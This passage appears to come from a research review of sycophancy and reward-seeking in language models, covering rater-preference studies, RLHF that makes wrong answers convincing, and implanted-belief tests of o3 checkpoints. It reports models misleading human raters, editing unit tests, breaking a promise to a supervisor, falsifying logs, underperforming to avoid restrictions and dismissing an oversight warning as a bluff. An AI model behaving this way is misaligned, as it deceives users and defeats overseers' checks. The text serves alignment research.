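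A 2023 replication, *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, found almost no tendency to agree with the user in OpenAI's pretrained models. A model that ignored the user's opinion would favour the answer matching it half the time. On average, davinci gave the matching answer a probability of 53.7%, and davinci-002 gave it 53.5%. An OpenAI employee who ran the test on the pretrained GPT-4 got 56.7%. Two of OpenAI's fine-tuned models did follow the user's opinion.

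Readers suggested several explanations for the disagreement. Perez asked whether the replication had averaged probabilities instead of counting how often the matching answer was the more likely one, but counting gave very similar results. Using Anthropic's exact wording at the end of the prompt changed the scores by a few points at most. Another reader suspected that Anthropic's "pretrained" models had received some other training first, which Perez denied. The difference remains unexplained. One commenter's plausible guess is that the result depends heavily on the text and the prompt, because pretrained models have read some websites where people agree and others where they argue.

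*Don't Blame The Preferences* comes closer to an answer because it follows three openly documented model families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, through every stage of training. It uses three tests. The first measures how often a model abandons correct answers to maths and medical questions when challenged. The second repeats Perez and colleagues' opinion questions. The third measures how often the model validates users, avoids direct advice or accepts their framing when answering personal questions. The table averages the results across the three families.

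| Test | Pretrained | After training on example answers | After training on preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Matches the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Social sycophancy | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the increase in matching opinions and in social sycophancy came when developers trained the models on example answers, before any preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one of the larger late increases, OLMo 3 matched users' opinions 82% of the time after preference training and 94% after a further stage of reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check. Gupta and colleagues found a similar late increase in how easily cues in the prompt mislead models.

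These results make it unlikely that raters' preferences are the main source of sycophancy, at least in small open models. Human approval could still contribute indirectly, because developers often collect example answers from assistants already trained on ratings, and a model could learn to agree with users from those examples. The pretrained scores are also less certain than the others, because the researchers had to discard incoherent or unclear replies before scoring.

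### What raters chose

Preferences could still reward agreement even if they aren't its main source. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train assistants. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which reply had more of each of 23 features, such as being truthful, assertive or in line with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a model of the raters' choices:

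P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φᵢ is +1, 0 or −1, depending on how the two replies compare on feature i. The weight αᵢ is how much raters favour that feature. The function σ turns the sum into a probability, as it does for reward models. This formula predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply raters preferred, though not always the best. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful replies. No feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, but a model trained on enough ratings can still detect an effect that small. If raters pick the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 56% of the time, each such comparison provides about 0.01 bits of evidence that they like agreement.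 Ten thousand comparisons provide about 100 bits, five times the 20 bits needed to pick one concept out of a million.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reanalyzes the same dataset and adds two others, with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect differed between datasets. The largest margins often occurred where agreeing was appropriate, which makes the preference for agreement look less like a taste for flattery. When a rater rewards agreement with a correct user, the label fits both intent and approval, so part of the preference that Sharma and colleagues measured may not distinguish the two.

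### Convincing wrong answers

To separate truth from persuasion, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions and asks for a comment. They compared a reply that endorsed the misconception with two truthful replies, one that only corrected it and one that also explained the user's mistake. For the endorsing reply, they used the best of 4,096 attempts, to imitate a capable model that had learned to persuade.

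The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the reply endorsing a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time, probably more because the correction lacked detail than because it was true. In the fairer comparison, with a correction that included an explanation, the reward model usually scored the truthful reply higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsing reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers who saw the same two kinds of reply also tended to choose the truthful one, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

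Sharma and colleagues then used the reward model to pick the best of 4,096 replies from a model told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen reply was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A judge that always prefers a truthful reply would have reduced this to about 25%. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model chose a sycophantic reply when a truthful one was available. For about a quarter, there was apparently no truthful reply to choose.

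Selection by the reward model nevertheless reduced sycophancy overall in this test. During the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others didn't. The model was already sycophantic when this stage began, which agrees with later results from open models.

The crowd-workers in this experiment didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so they had no reason to feel flattered by a reply that endorsed one. Their mistakes therefore show how often a wrong answer seemed correct to someone who couldn't look it up.

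### Training against hurried raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They distinguish three kinds of reward. The true reward depends on whether an answer is correct, human approval depends on whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the training reward is an automatic stand-in for that person's judgment.

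One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version against a reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and another against a reward model trained on general chatbot preference data. Both versions started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

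The other task was programming. In a pilot study, people checking a program wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This stand-in for a human rater resembles the rater of the date function, who checks only three dates in 2025. Passing the two tests correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. Actual correctness, measured by an average of 34 tests per problem, correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

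The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. They gave readers three minutes per question and programmers ten, let the programmers run their own tests, and paid more for correct verdicts. Nobody knew whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, counting only questions that both versions got wrong.

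| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed. Raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become lazier. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model's training, which means the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

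Reinforcement learning changed the kind of wrong answers the model gave. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented quotations sounded authoritative. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on tests, which the programs tended to pass. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set, while the original model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

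As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This is good evidence that errors became more persuasive because of flaws in the training reward, not because of reinforcement learning in general.

### The dispute over the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the set-up made this outcome almost inevitable. They were planning to build on the study's code when they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

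Chandna and colleagues found that the reward models were never given the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible. The language model was given only the start of it, because the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. When the researchers asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages contained enough information to settle the question, it answered no for 88.6% of the training examples. A model trained this way can learn to write plausible arguments but not to find the correct answer. The problem was milder in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions lost their ending. A limit of 384 tokens on each program may also have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read.

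The critics then reran the version with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both models, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved in the original study.

In their summary, they attribute the earlier failure entirely to the missing text, but their results don't support this. When they cut the passages again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance, but they no longer saw reward hacking, which they defined as training reward rising while accuracy falls. So the original failure also depended on the older model or its prompts. Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the original claim, which was about approval rising while accuracy stays flat.

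Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, the programming task, or the version with the task-specific reward model. They would be somewhat surprised if the cut text explained most of the programming result. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' own feedback. But they object that the original study doesn't show how strong the incentive is in ordinary training.

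Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws were part of the design, meant to simulate flawed supervision, and that people with little time can't check a long article either. They still call the deception unintended because they hadn't prompted, trained or rewarded the model to deceive people, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree. They added that training software commonly shortens long inputs and that many companies can't afford to avoid this.

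A reader who commented on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an earlier version of the criticism, found the reply unconvincing. The criticized study had presented its training as standard and contrasted it with studies that use rewards "designed to be hacked". The reader and several papers that cite the study had accepted this description. A table in the study's appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, but the main text never explains the omission.

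The criticism seems right about the question-answering results. A hurried person can search the passage, as the raters in the study could, but the reward model had nothing to search. Those results show what happens when neither the model nor its grader can find out the truth, which is an extreme case of the pressure towards approval near the limit of a model's abilities. The programming results are more robust, because measurements showed that their grader resembled a real one and most of the problem descriptions were complete.

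### Looking correct without a rater in mind

These experiments measure the proxy "looks correct". The raters in the programming study weren't defending their own code, and they earned more for spotting a wrong program than for approving it, so praise or agreement wouldn't have helped win their approval. An experiment on "what the user likes to hear" needs raters with a stake in the answer, such as users who rate replies to their own questions. For the same reason, the critics distinguish between feedback from users and feedback from paid annotators, whose judgements most training uses.

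The false positive rate could have risen even if the model had no concept of a person checking its work. Programs that crash on simple inputs fail the two simplest tests, so training removes crashes first and leaves the subtler errors. People who check code often look for crashes too, for example where a program reads past the end of a list, so they would find the remaining mistakes hard to notice. Wen and colleagues suggest that models may learn to predict and exploit the tests that people write, but a simpler explanation is that one person's simple tests resemble another's.

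They also tried a probe that had separated honest from sabotaged programs with an AUROC of 99.3% in a model trained to write flawed code on a trigger. The probe did little better than guessing on their own trained model. That model may have had no internal signal for deceiving anyone, it may not have known that its programs were wrong, or the probe may have learned something specific to the sabotaged model. The prompts contained no information about who would judge the answers, so the study couldn't test whether the model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the judges.

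### What better raters change

If a grader's ignorance creates the gap between correct and convincing answers, a better-informed grader should shrink it. The critics' rerun supports this. Once the reward model could read the passage, it could reward the true answer, and the language model learned to give it. The new reward model was also instructed to distrust quotations that didn't match the passage word for word, which removes one of the tricks in the original study. But the language model was small, its grader was automated, and 28% of its answers were still wrong. No human raters saw those wrong answers, so they could be easier or harder to catch than the errors in the original study.

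Sharma and colleagues got a similar improvement simply by adding a request for truthful replies to the start of the conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored. Replies picked this way were less sycophantic, though still far from what a perfect judge would have picked. The reward model evidently had information about truth that it didn't fully use when scoring ordinary conversations.

Rewarding correctness alone also has a drawback. In the control experiment by Wen and colleagues, the question-answering model trained on the true reward gave more correct answers with poor explanations, and raters often marked themselves unsure. A developer who trusted those raters might have preferred the less accurate model. In the programming task, the raters became more confident and better calibrated, probably because they could run a program instead of relying on the model's argument for it.

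None of these studies gave human raters help from a model. Wen and colleagues list several forms of help, such as splitting up a task, writing tests, criticizing answers or staging a debate, and observe that few studies had tried these on subtle, misleading errors. Assistance will probably shrink the gap for errors the assistant can find, but training would then favour errors that both the rater and the assistant miss, though these should be rarer.

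## Experiments that set the grader's preference against the user's

In the experiments with human raters, the models learned from their scores what won approval, but a model can also learn this by reading. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on "reward model sycophants", in which a model catered even to supposed reward model biases that it knew about only from invented documents.

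The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning, which changes a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents that treat a claim as true. Researchers first describe a world in which the claim holds, and a language model turns the description into thousands of news articles, memos and academic papers. The model under study then learns to predict this text, as it did with other text in pretraining. Afterwards it answers questions, and often acts, as if the claim were true.

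### How deep the implanted beliefs go

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a limit to the method. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. They then used reinforcement learning on coding problems with incorrect tests, which taught the model to cheat. Learning to cheat can cause emergent misalignment, and they wanted to know whether it still would after the model had been trained to treat cheating as acceptable.

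The documents changed what the model wrote about reward hacking, even in debates and under hostile instructions. But after learning to cheat, it behaved worse elsewhere than a model that had learned to cheat without the documents. On a combined measure of misalignment, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

Other documents steered the model as intended. About 19,000 of them described reward hackers as judging moral questions by their consequences. Learning to cheat made a model trained on these documents reason this way much more often, but had no such effect on a model that hadn't seen them. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but, at the scale they tested, can't override one from pretraining, such as the link between cheating and being a bad AI. They tested one model on one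 set of tasks, and they think a larger or more specific set of documents might have overridden that link.

The reward-model biases fit this explanation. The study that supposedly discovered them was fictitious, so the model presumably had no earlier beliefs about it that the documents had to override.

### A proxy that training can't rule out

Moving the coin in a few levels helped the CoinRun agent because running to the end of those levels no longer earned the reward. Developers can't fix the proxy "whatever the grader rewards" this way, because a model that predicts its grader will adapt to any correction of the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that training then can't penalize such a model.

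Researchers can distinguish a model that serves users from one that serves its grader by changing the model's beliefs and observing its behaviour. A model that serves users should keep doing so if it learns that its grader wants something different, while a model that serves its grader should change its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, which they change using invented documents.

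They chose coding habits that have no right answer. A Python program can build a list in one line, called a comprehension, or step by step in a loop. It can put text in single or double quotes, and it can catch errors and carry on or stop as soon as something goes wrong. The documents attributed preferences about these habits to four authorities:

- the automated grader that scores the model's code in training
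- the developers who use AI coding assistants
- OpenAI's leadership
- a fictional European law, included as a control because a model has little reason to think about it while coding

The method works only if the model already has concepts that match the authorities in the documents, so it depends on the researchers' view that the grader, the user and the developer are natural abstractions. They expect models to represent all three more clearly as they become more capable. But they warn that extensive reinforcement learning could give a model concepts that ordinary text doesn't describe well, and the documents might then fail to match them.

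### Why one preference wasn't enough

The researchers first used documents to teach a model only one authority's preference, then checked whether its code changed. They tested this method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, so they knew what result to expect. The code changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described.

The models' written reasoning showed why. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, had learned from the documents that European law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. It would also affect a model that cares only about users, because such a model could take the grader's preference as a sign of what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer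 and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, adds that documents about comprehensions might make a model more likely to write them simply by mentioning them.

The researchers solved this by giving the model two authorities that disagree. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies read equally often about comprehensions and loops, and neither can please both authorities. If f is a feature such as comprehensions, ¬f is its opposite, G is the grader and D is the opposing authority, the measure is

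Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − logit R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

where R is the share of a copy's programs that have the feature, and logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)) is the logarithm of its odds. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one means that it sides with the other authority. A value near zero is ambiguous, since the two authorities may pull equally hard or the model may not have thought of either.

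Højmark and colleagues use odds because a plain difference in percentages shrinks near 0% and 100%. Going from 98% to 99% is a change of only one point, but it doubles the odds, as does going from 50% to 67%, so both count as the same size of change in the formula.

Each side of a conflict had about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, and the researchers matched the sides closely in length. The documents described only what the authorities preferred, never how AI models responded, so that a model could not change its style by imitating the models in the documents.

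### Three models trained to please someone

Nobody knows in advance whom a real model is trying to please, so the researchers tested their measure on three models they had built for the purpose. To build each one, they put gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, in workspaces where the grader, the user and the leadership wanted incompatible things, and told it to side with one of them. They kept the attempts in which it did so, rewrote the reasoning so that pleasing this authority looked like the model's own goal, and fine-tuned a fresh copy on the edited attempts.

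| Model trained to please | Names that authority when asked whom it serves | Takes that authority's side in new conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| The grader | 99% | 67% |
| The user | 82% | 72% |
| OpenAI's leadership | 94% | 70% |

On short Python exercises, the paired documents identified the right authority for all three models. When the researchers gave the grader and users opposing preferences, the grader-pleasing model's use of comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points between its two copies. The method also worked for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models on three further sets of coding tasks, but the user-pleasing model slightly favored the grader's preference on average across those sets.

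Højmark and colleagues attribute this result to the particular model rather than the measure. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader, and earlier versions of the user-pleasing model sometimes reasoned that OpenAI's policies outrank users. The model had also learned its role less thoroughly than the other two, and its preference for the grader shrank when the researchers used more varied training data. On all four sets of tasks, the trained model leaned more toward the user than gpt-oss-120b did.

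These explanations are plausible, but even a model trained to please users appeared to prefer its grader on most of the tests. A gap in the grader's favour is therefore weak evidence that a model mainly aims to please its grader. Comparing two versions of the same model is safer, because a general tilt toward the grader affects both. The study's main findings come from such comparisons.

### The grader's pull during o3's training

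Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3, all from a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding habits, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They then examined the style of the copies' code on 14 sets of tasks, ten of which included a moral conflict, such as whether to disable a monitor.

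On average, the late checkpoint sided with the grader more than the early one did, whether the grader's preference conflicted with the user, the leadership or European law. The gaps changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader. Reinforcement learning therefore did more than make the model more responsive to whatever the documents claimed.

The trend was strong on the short Python exercises, but on tasks that combined code with an ethical dilemma, the researchers estimated only a 17% probability that the grader's preference had gained on the user's. The evidence was also unclear on realistic programming exercises. The researchers don't know why the results differed. The last two kinds of task may bring out less reward-seeking, or the model may be less likely to recall the documents while working on them.

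Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other version reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave the model a programming task that it could finish only with a restricted editing tool. To get access to the tool, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often the model made the promise and then used the tool.

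| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often without any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing. But after reading documents in which the grader rewards honesty, it nearly always kept its promise, even though its developer's leadership supposedly wanted the task done. Reward-seeking can therefore produce honest behaviour, but only while the model thinks the grader rewards honesty. On a task that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, the gap between the two sets of documents was again large for the late checkpoint and small for the early one.

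When researchers asked directly what the grader or its opponent preferred, every checkpoint usually remembered correctly, and memory of the opponent's preference didn't get steadily worse with training. In one attempt at the promise task, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule against breaking commitments, reasoned that the tests would fail if it followed the rule, and used the tool anyway. Reinforcement learning seems to have changed how much weight the model gave each preference, which fits the idea that training selects among concepts a model already has.

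The evidence that pretraining supplied those concepts is less direct, because Højmark and colleagues didn't test a purely pretrained model. Even the earliest checkpoint had been through some reinforcement learning.

### Other explanations for the trend

The late checkpoint mentioned the documents more often in its reasoning, so it may have sided with the grader partly because it remembered them better while coding. To check this, the researchers looked only at attempts in which the model had correctly recalled an authority's preference. The grader's lead still grew between the early and late checkpoints. But on each of the ten sets with a moral conflict, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts, so the result is only weak evidence against the recall explanation.

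When the checkpoints mentioned the documents, they almost always mentioned the grader's preference and rarely anyone else's. The grader's documents may have been easier to remember for some unrelated reason, or this may be a symptom of reward-seeking, since a model that seeks an authority's approval presumably focuses most on that authority's preferences. Results from the leadership-pleasing model support the second explanation. After learning what both the leadership and European law preferred, it stated the law's preference correctly only 27% of the time. When the researchers trained it on the same documents about the law without the competing ones, it was correct every time.

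The late checkpoint might also have found it less plausible that users or executives care about quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues asked the early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents seemed on a scale from 1 to 20. The late checkpoint's ratings were 0.2 to 0.9 points lower for all four authorities. They treat this as weak evidence, since a model's rating of a document may not reflect how much the document influenced it.

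The researchers didn't test whether the late checkpoint had simply learned to associate good code with being graded. They suggest an experiment in which the grader's preference conflicts with Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely connected with code as grading is. If the model still followed the grader's preference, that explanation would look much less likely.

Nearly all the results also come from single fine-tuning runs. The researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, using an earlier recipe, and the rates stayed within 4 to 6 points of each other. This spread probably understates the noise, because the five sets of documents overlapped heavily. The late checkpoint's 78-point gap on the promise task is far too large to be noise of this kind, but the early checkpoint's 16-point gap is less certain.

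The trend comes from one reinforcement learning run of one family of models, mostly on short and simple coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find a recipe that worked, so if the method found nothing in a new model, the documents might be the reason. They add that a more capable model might notice that its beliefs had been implanted, and then hide its preferences.

### Models that learned to cheat on tests

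If the theory about label errors is right, training that rewards cheating should increase the grader's influence, because in every successful cheat the grader approves something the developer didn't want. Højmark and colleagues tested this on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had rewarded for code that passed unit tests. The models had learned to edit the tests. The table shows the gap in the grader's favour for comprehensions, in percentage points.

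| Model | Against users, before cheating | Against users, after | Average against all three authorities, before | Average against all three authorities, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 29 | 83 | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned cheating on tests, and using a list comprehension doesn't help a model cheat. If a model had learned only to edit test files, we would not expect it to give more weight to its grader's preferences about how to write lists. The gpt-oss-120b result suggests that rewarding one kind of cheating taught the model something more general about serving its grader.

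Kimi K2.5 changed much less. Redwood had the impression that Kimi had absorbed the training less thoroughly, which would explain the difference. The documents were also about OpenAI's grader, and Kimi isn't an OpenAI model, so it may not have treated that grader as its own.

Fine-tuning on the documents may also have weakened what the models had learned from Redwood. Afterwards, the gpt-oss-120b cheater edited test files in 2% of attempts, no more than the unmodified model. But it still passed a deliberately impossible test in 39% of attempts, mostly by writing a special case for the test, compared with 16% for the unmodified model.

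### Stating the grader's preference in the prompt

Researchers could save a lot of work by stating the conflict in the prompt, for example that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and then swapping the two. When Højmark and colleagues instructed a model to please either the grader or the user, this test reliably identified which one. Both o3 checkpoints favoured the grader, but this preference didn't grow from the early to the late checkpoint, and in many comparisons it shrank. Five other prompt-based evaluations showed no consistent trend.

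The researchers think that capable models recognize a stated conflict as a test and reason about what the tester wants. In one case, a model decided that the grader's stated preference was a trap and sided with the leadership. The late checkpoint was also generally worse at following instructions in a prompt, which would shrink its gaps. Both points are reasonable, but the researchers also argue against the prompts because only the documents show the increase they expected, and matching their expectation doesn't establish which method is right.

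A simpler prompting test did show an increase over the same training run. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes prompts that ask for one kind of number but include a stray line of data offering a reward for another. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asks for a random odd number, the data show that a grader rewards even ones, and the late checkpoint answers 4. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved the same way in a similar experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

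The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3 did, across different wordings of the instructions. As training went on, the model increasingly followed hints labelled "score" or "grade", but it didn't follow hints labelled "cost" or "loss". So it was responding to what the label meant, not just to any number the prompt favoured. It also worked out a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read.

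The researchers then made the user's wishes harder to misunderstand. The late checkpoint still followed the hint in some attempts when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned. It also did so when the prompt warned that a person would read its reasoning after any violation, and in several of those attempts it reasoned that the threat was probably a bluff. These cases are hard to explain as misunderstandings of what the user wanted.

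Commenters on the experiment disagreed about why the model wanted the reward. One thought that a model seeking reward to serve some longer-term goal would avoid such obvious bait, because taking it reveals the problem. Another replied that the model had little reason to expect serious retraining over a toy example, and that its reasoning was too convoluted to settle the question. On either view, the model acted on what it thought the grader wanted even though it knew the user wanted something else.

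### Written reasoning about graders

The o3 checkpoints also wrote about their graders without any special documents or hints. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), calls this metagaming, after players who use knowledge from outside a game to choose a move inside it. A model metagames when it reasons about scoring or oversight that isn't part of its scenario, such as hidden tests that might run after it submits its code.

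Metagaming differs from reward-seeking. A model might think about its grader and then ignore what the grader wants, or it might act on beliefs about the grader that it doesn't write down, as Anthropic's work on activations suggests.

Metagaming became more common over o3's capabilities training, both in tests of alignment and in difficult engineering tasks. On the alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. The late checkpoint also searched more often for files that might contain a grader. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming, which also occurred on a task where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

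Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that successful reward hacking remained very rare in training over this period. If the graders were seldom fooled, label errors, which gave approval its main advantage in the earlier calculation, probably didn't drive the increase. The cause may be that guessing what a hidden test will check helps a model score well on many kinds of task, including tasks where the grader is right. Removing the grader's mistakes might then do little to stop a model from thinking about its grader.

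More reasoning about reward didn't always change the model's behaviour. In one test, the model could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers. Over training, it considered more and more possibilities for what the test might reward, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. The researchers couldn't tell from its written reasoning why it chose to misbehave.

They also compared the late checkpoint with the released o3, which had been through safety training.

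| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint → released o3 | Misbehaviour, late checkpoint → released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid penalties | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring badly to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported |

Some of this reasoning also occurs in ordinary use. In samples of recent traffic, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. The figures come from different models, so they aren't comparable.

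The log test has the most encouraging numbers, but they have two possible explanations. Safety training may have taught o3 to report honestly for the reasons its developers intended, or it may have taught o3 to stop writing about its grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which. The paired documents could help because they don't rely on what a model writes in its reasoning, but the o3 results from that method cover only checkpoints from before safety training.

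## Experiments that suppress the proxy or point at the intended concept

Højmark and colleagues measured which concept a model follows without trying to change it, but trying to change it is also informative. A developer could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same ambiguous data and block the proxy in one of them. If the blocked copy then acts on the intended concept, pretraining had made both concepts available, and the developer can change which one the model follows. If it learns nothing useful or turns to another proxy, the intended concept was harder to reach.

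The reader who suggested temporarily removing a model's concepts of what people say didn't expect it to work. Researchers have since built several versions of the idea, mostly for proxies much simpler than approval.

### Blocking a direction while the model trains

Casademunt and colleagues introduced the most literal version, concept ablation fine-tuning, in 2025. They find one or more directions that represent the unwanted concept and remove them from the activations throughout fine-tuning. For a single direction v of length 1, they replace the activations h with

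h − (h · v)v

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method removes a direction both when the model computes its answer and when training works out how to change the weights, so fine-tuning gains little by making the model rely on that direction. The researchers test the finished model with the direction left in place.

The method has reduced emergent misalignment, in which models trained on narrowly harmful data tend to learn a general concept of harmful answers. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), it cut misaligned answers about tenfold in the two models that Casademunt and colleagues tested, which had 24 and 32 billion parameters. Blocking a concept therefore changed the outcome of training.

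Riché and colleagues compared concept ablation with several other methods in nine settings where the training answers showed a wanted trait and an unwanted one together. On average, it gave a worse trade-off between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one than either steering or a well-chosen prompt. In one setting, the data taught a pretrained model with no chat training to write in capitals and to agree with users. Concept ablation, steering and prompting all failed to suppress the sycophancy there.

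### Adding the trait so that the weights need not learn it

*Persona Vectors* proposed preventative steering, which adds the direction for an unwanted trait to the activations throughout fine-tuning instead of suppressing it. The steering stops once fine-tuning ends. Because the added direction already produces the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues tried this while fine-tuning three chat models on sycophantic answers. Without steering, this training raised the trait score to at least 89%. The table shows the score after training with the strongest steering, and two measures of how often the model complied with harmful requests.

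| Model | Sycophancy after steered training | Harmful requests that succeeded (HarmBench), unsteered → steered | Unsafe prompts obeyed (XSTest), unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 8.5% → 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 20% → 14% | Rose slightly |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% | 48% → 48% | 42% → 59% |

Steering suppressed much of the sycophancy in Llama and far less in the larger Qwen model. Capability changed little, with scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, varying by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs. But the two safety measures moved in different directions, and a similar experiment with a direction for hallucination changed how the models handled harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination, so a direction computed for one trait evidently affects others. Each figure comes from a single training run. Tang and colleagues also chose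 the layer for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by scaling up from the smaller model, which may partly explain its weak result.

Preventative steering also seems to suit training on examples better than training on rewards. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found it excellent at preventing emergent misalignment when models trained on examples. But in reinforcement learning, adding an "evil" direction could stop the model from learning the task at all. This is a serious limitation because much of the evidence that models think about their graders comes from reinforcement learning.

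### Penalizing a shortcut in reinforcement learning

In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), Wu and Tang changed the reward rather than the model's activations. They trained two small chat models on programming problems and let them edit the tests that scored their work. At first, both models tried to rewrite the tests but did it badly, so they went back to solving the problems. When honest solutions earned too little reward, the models returned to the tests and replaced the checks with print statements that always passed.

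Whether cheating returned depended on how much reward the models earned honestly. When given easier problems, one of the models kept solving them and never went back to cheating. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count in each training step, both models returned to cheating sooner. These results fit the earlier prediction that the pressure towards a proxy is greatest near the limit of a model's abilities.

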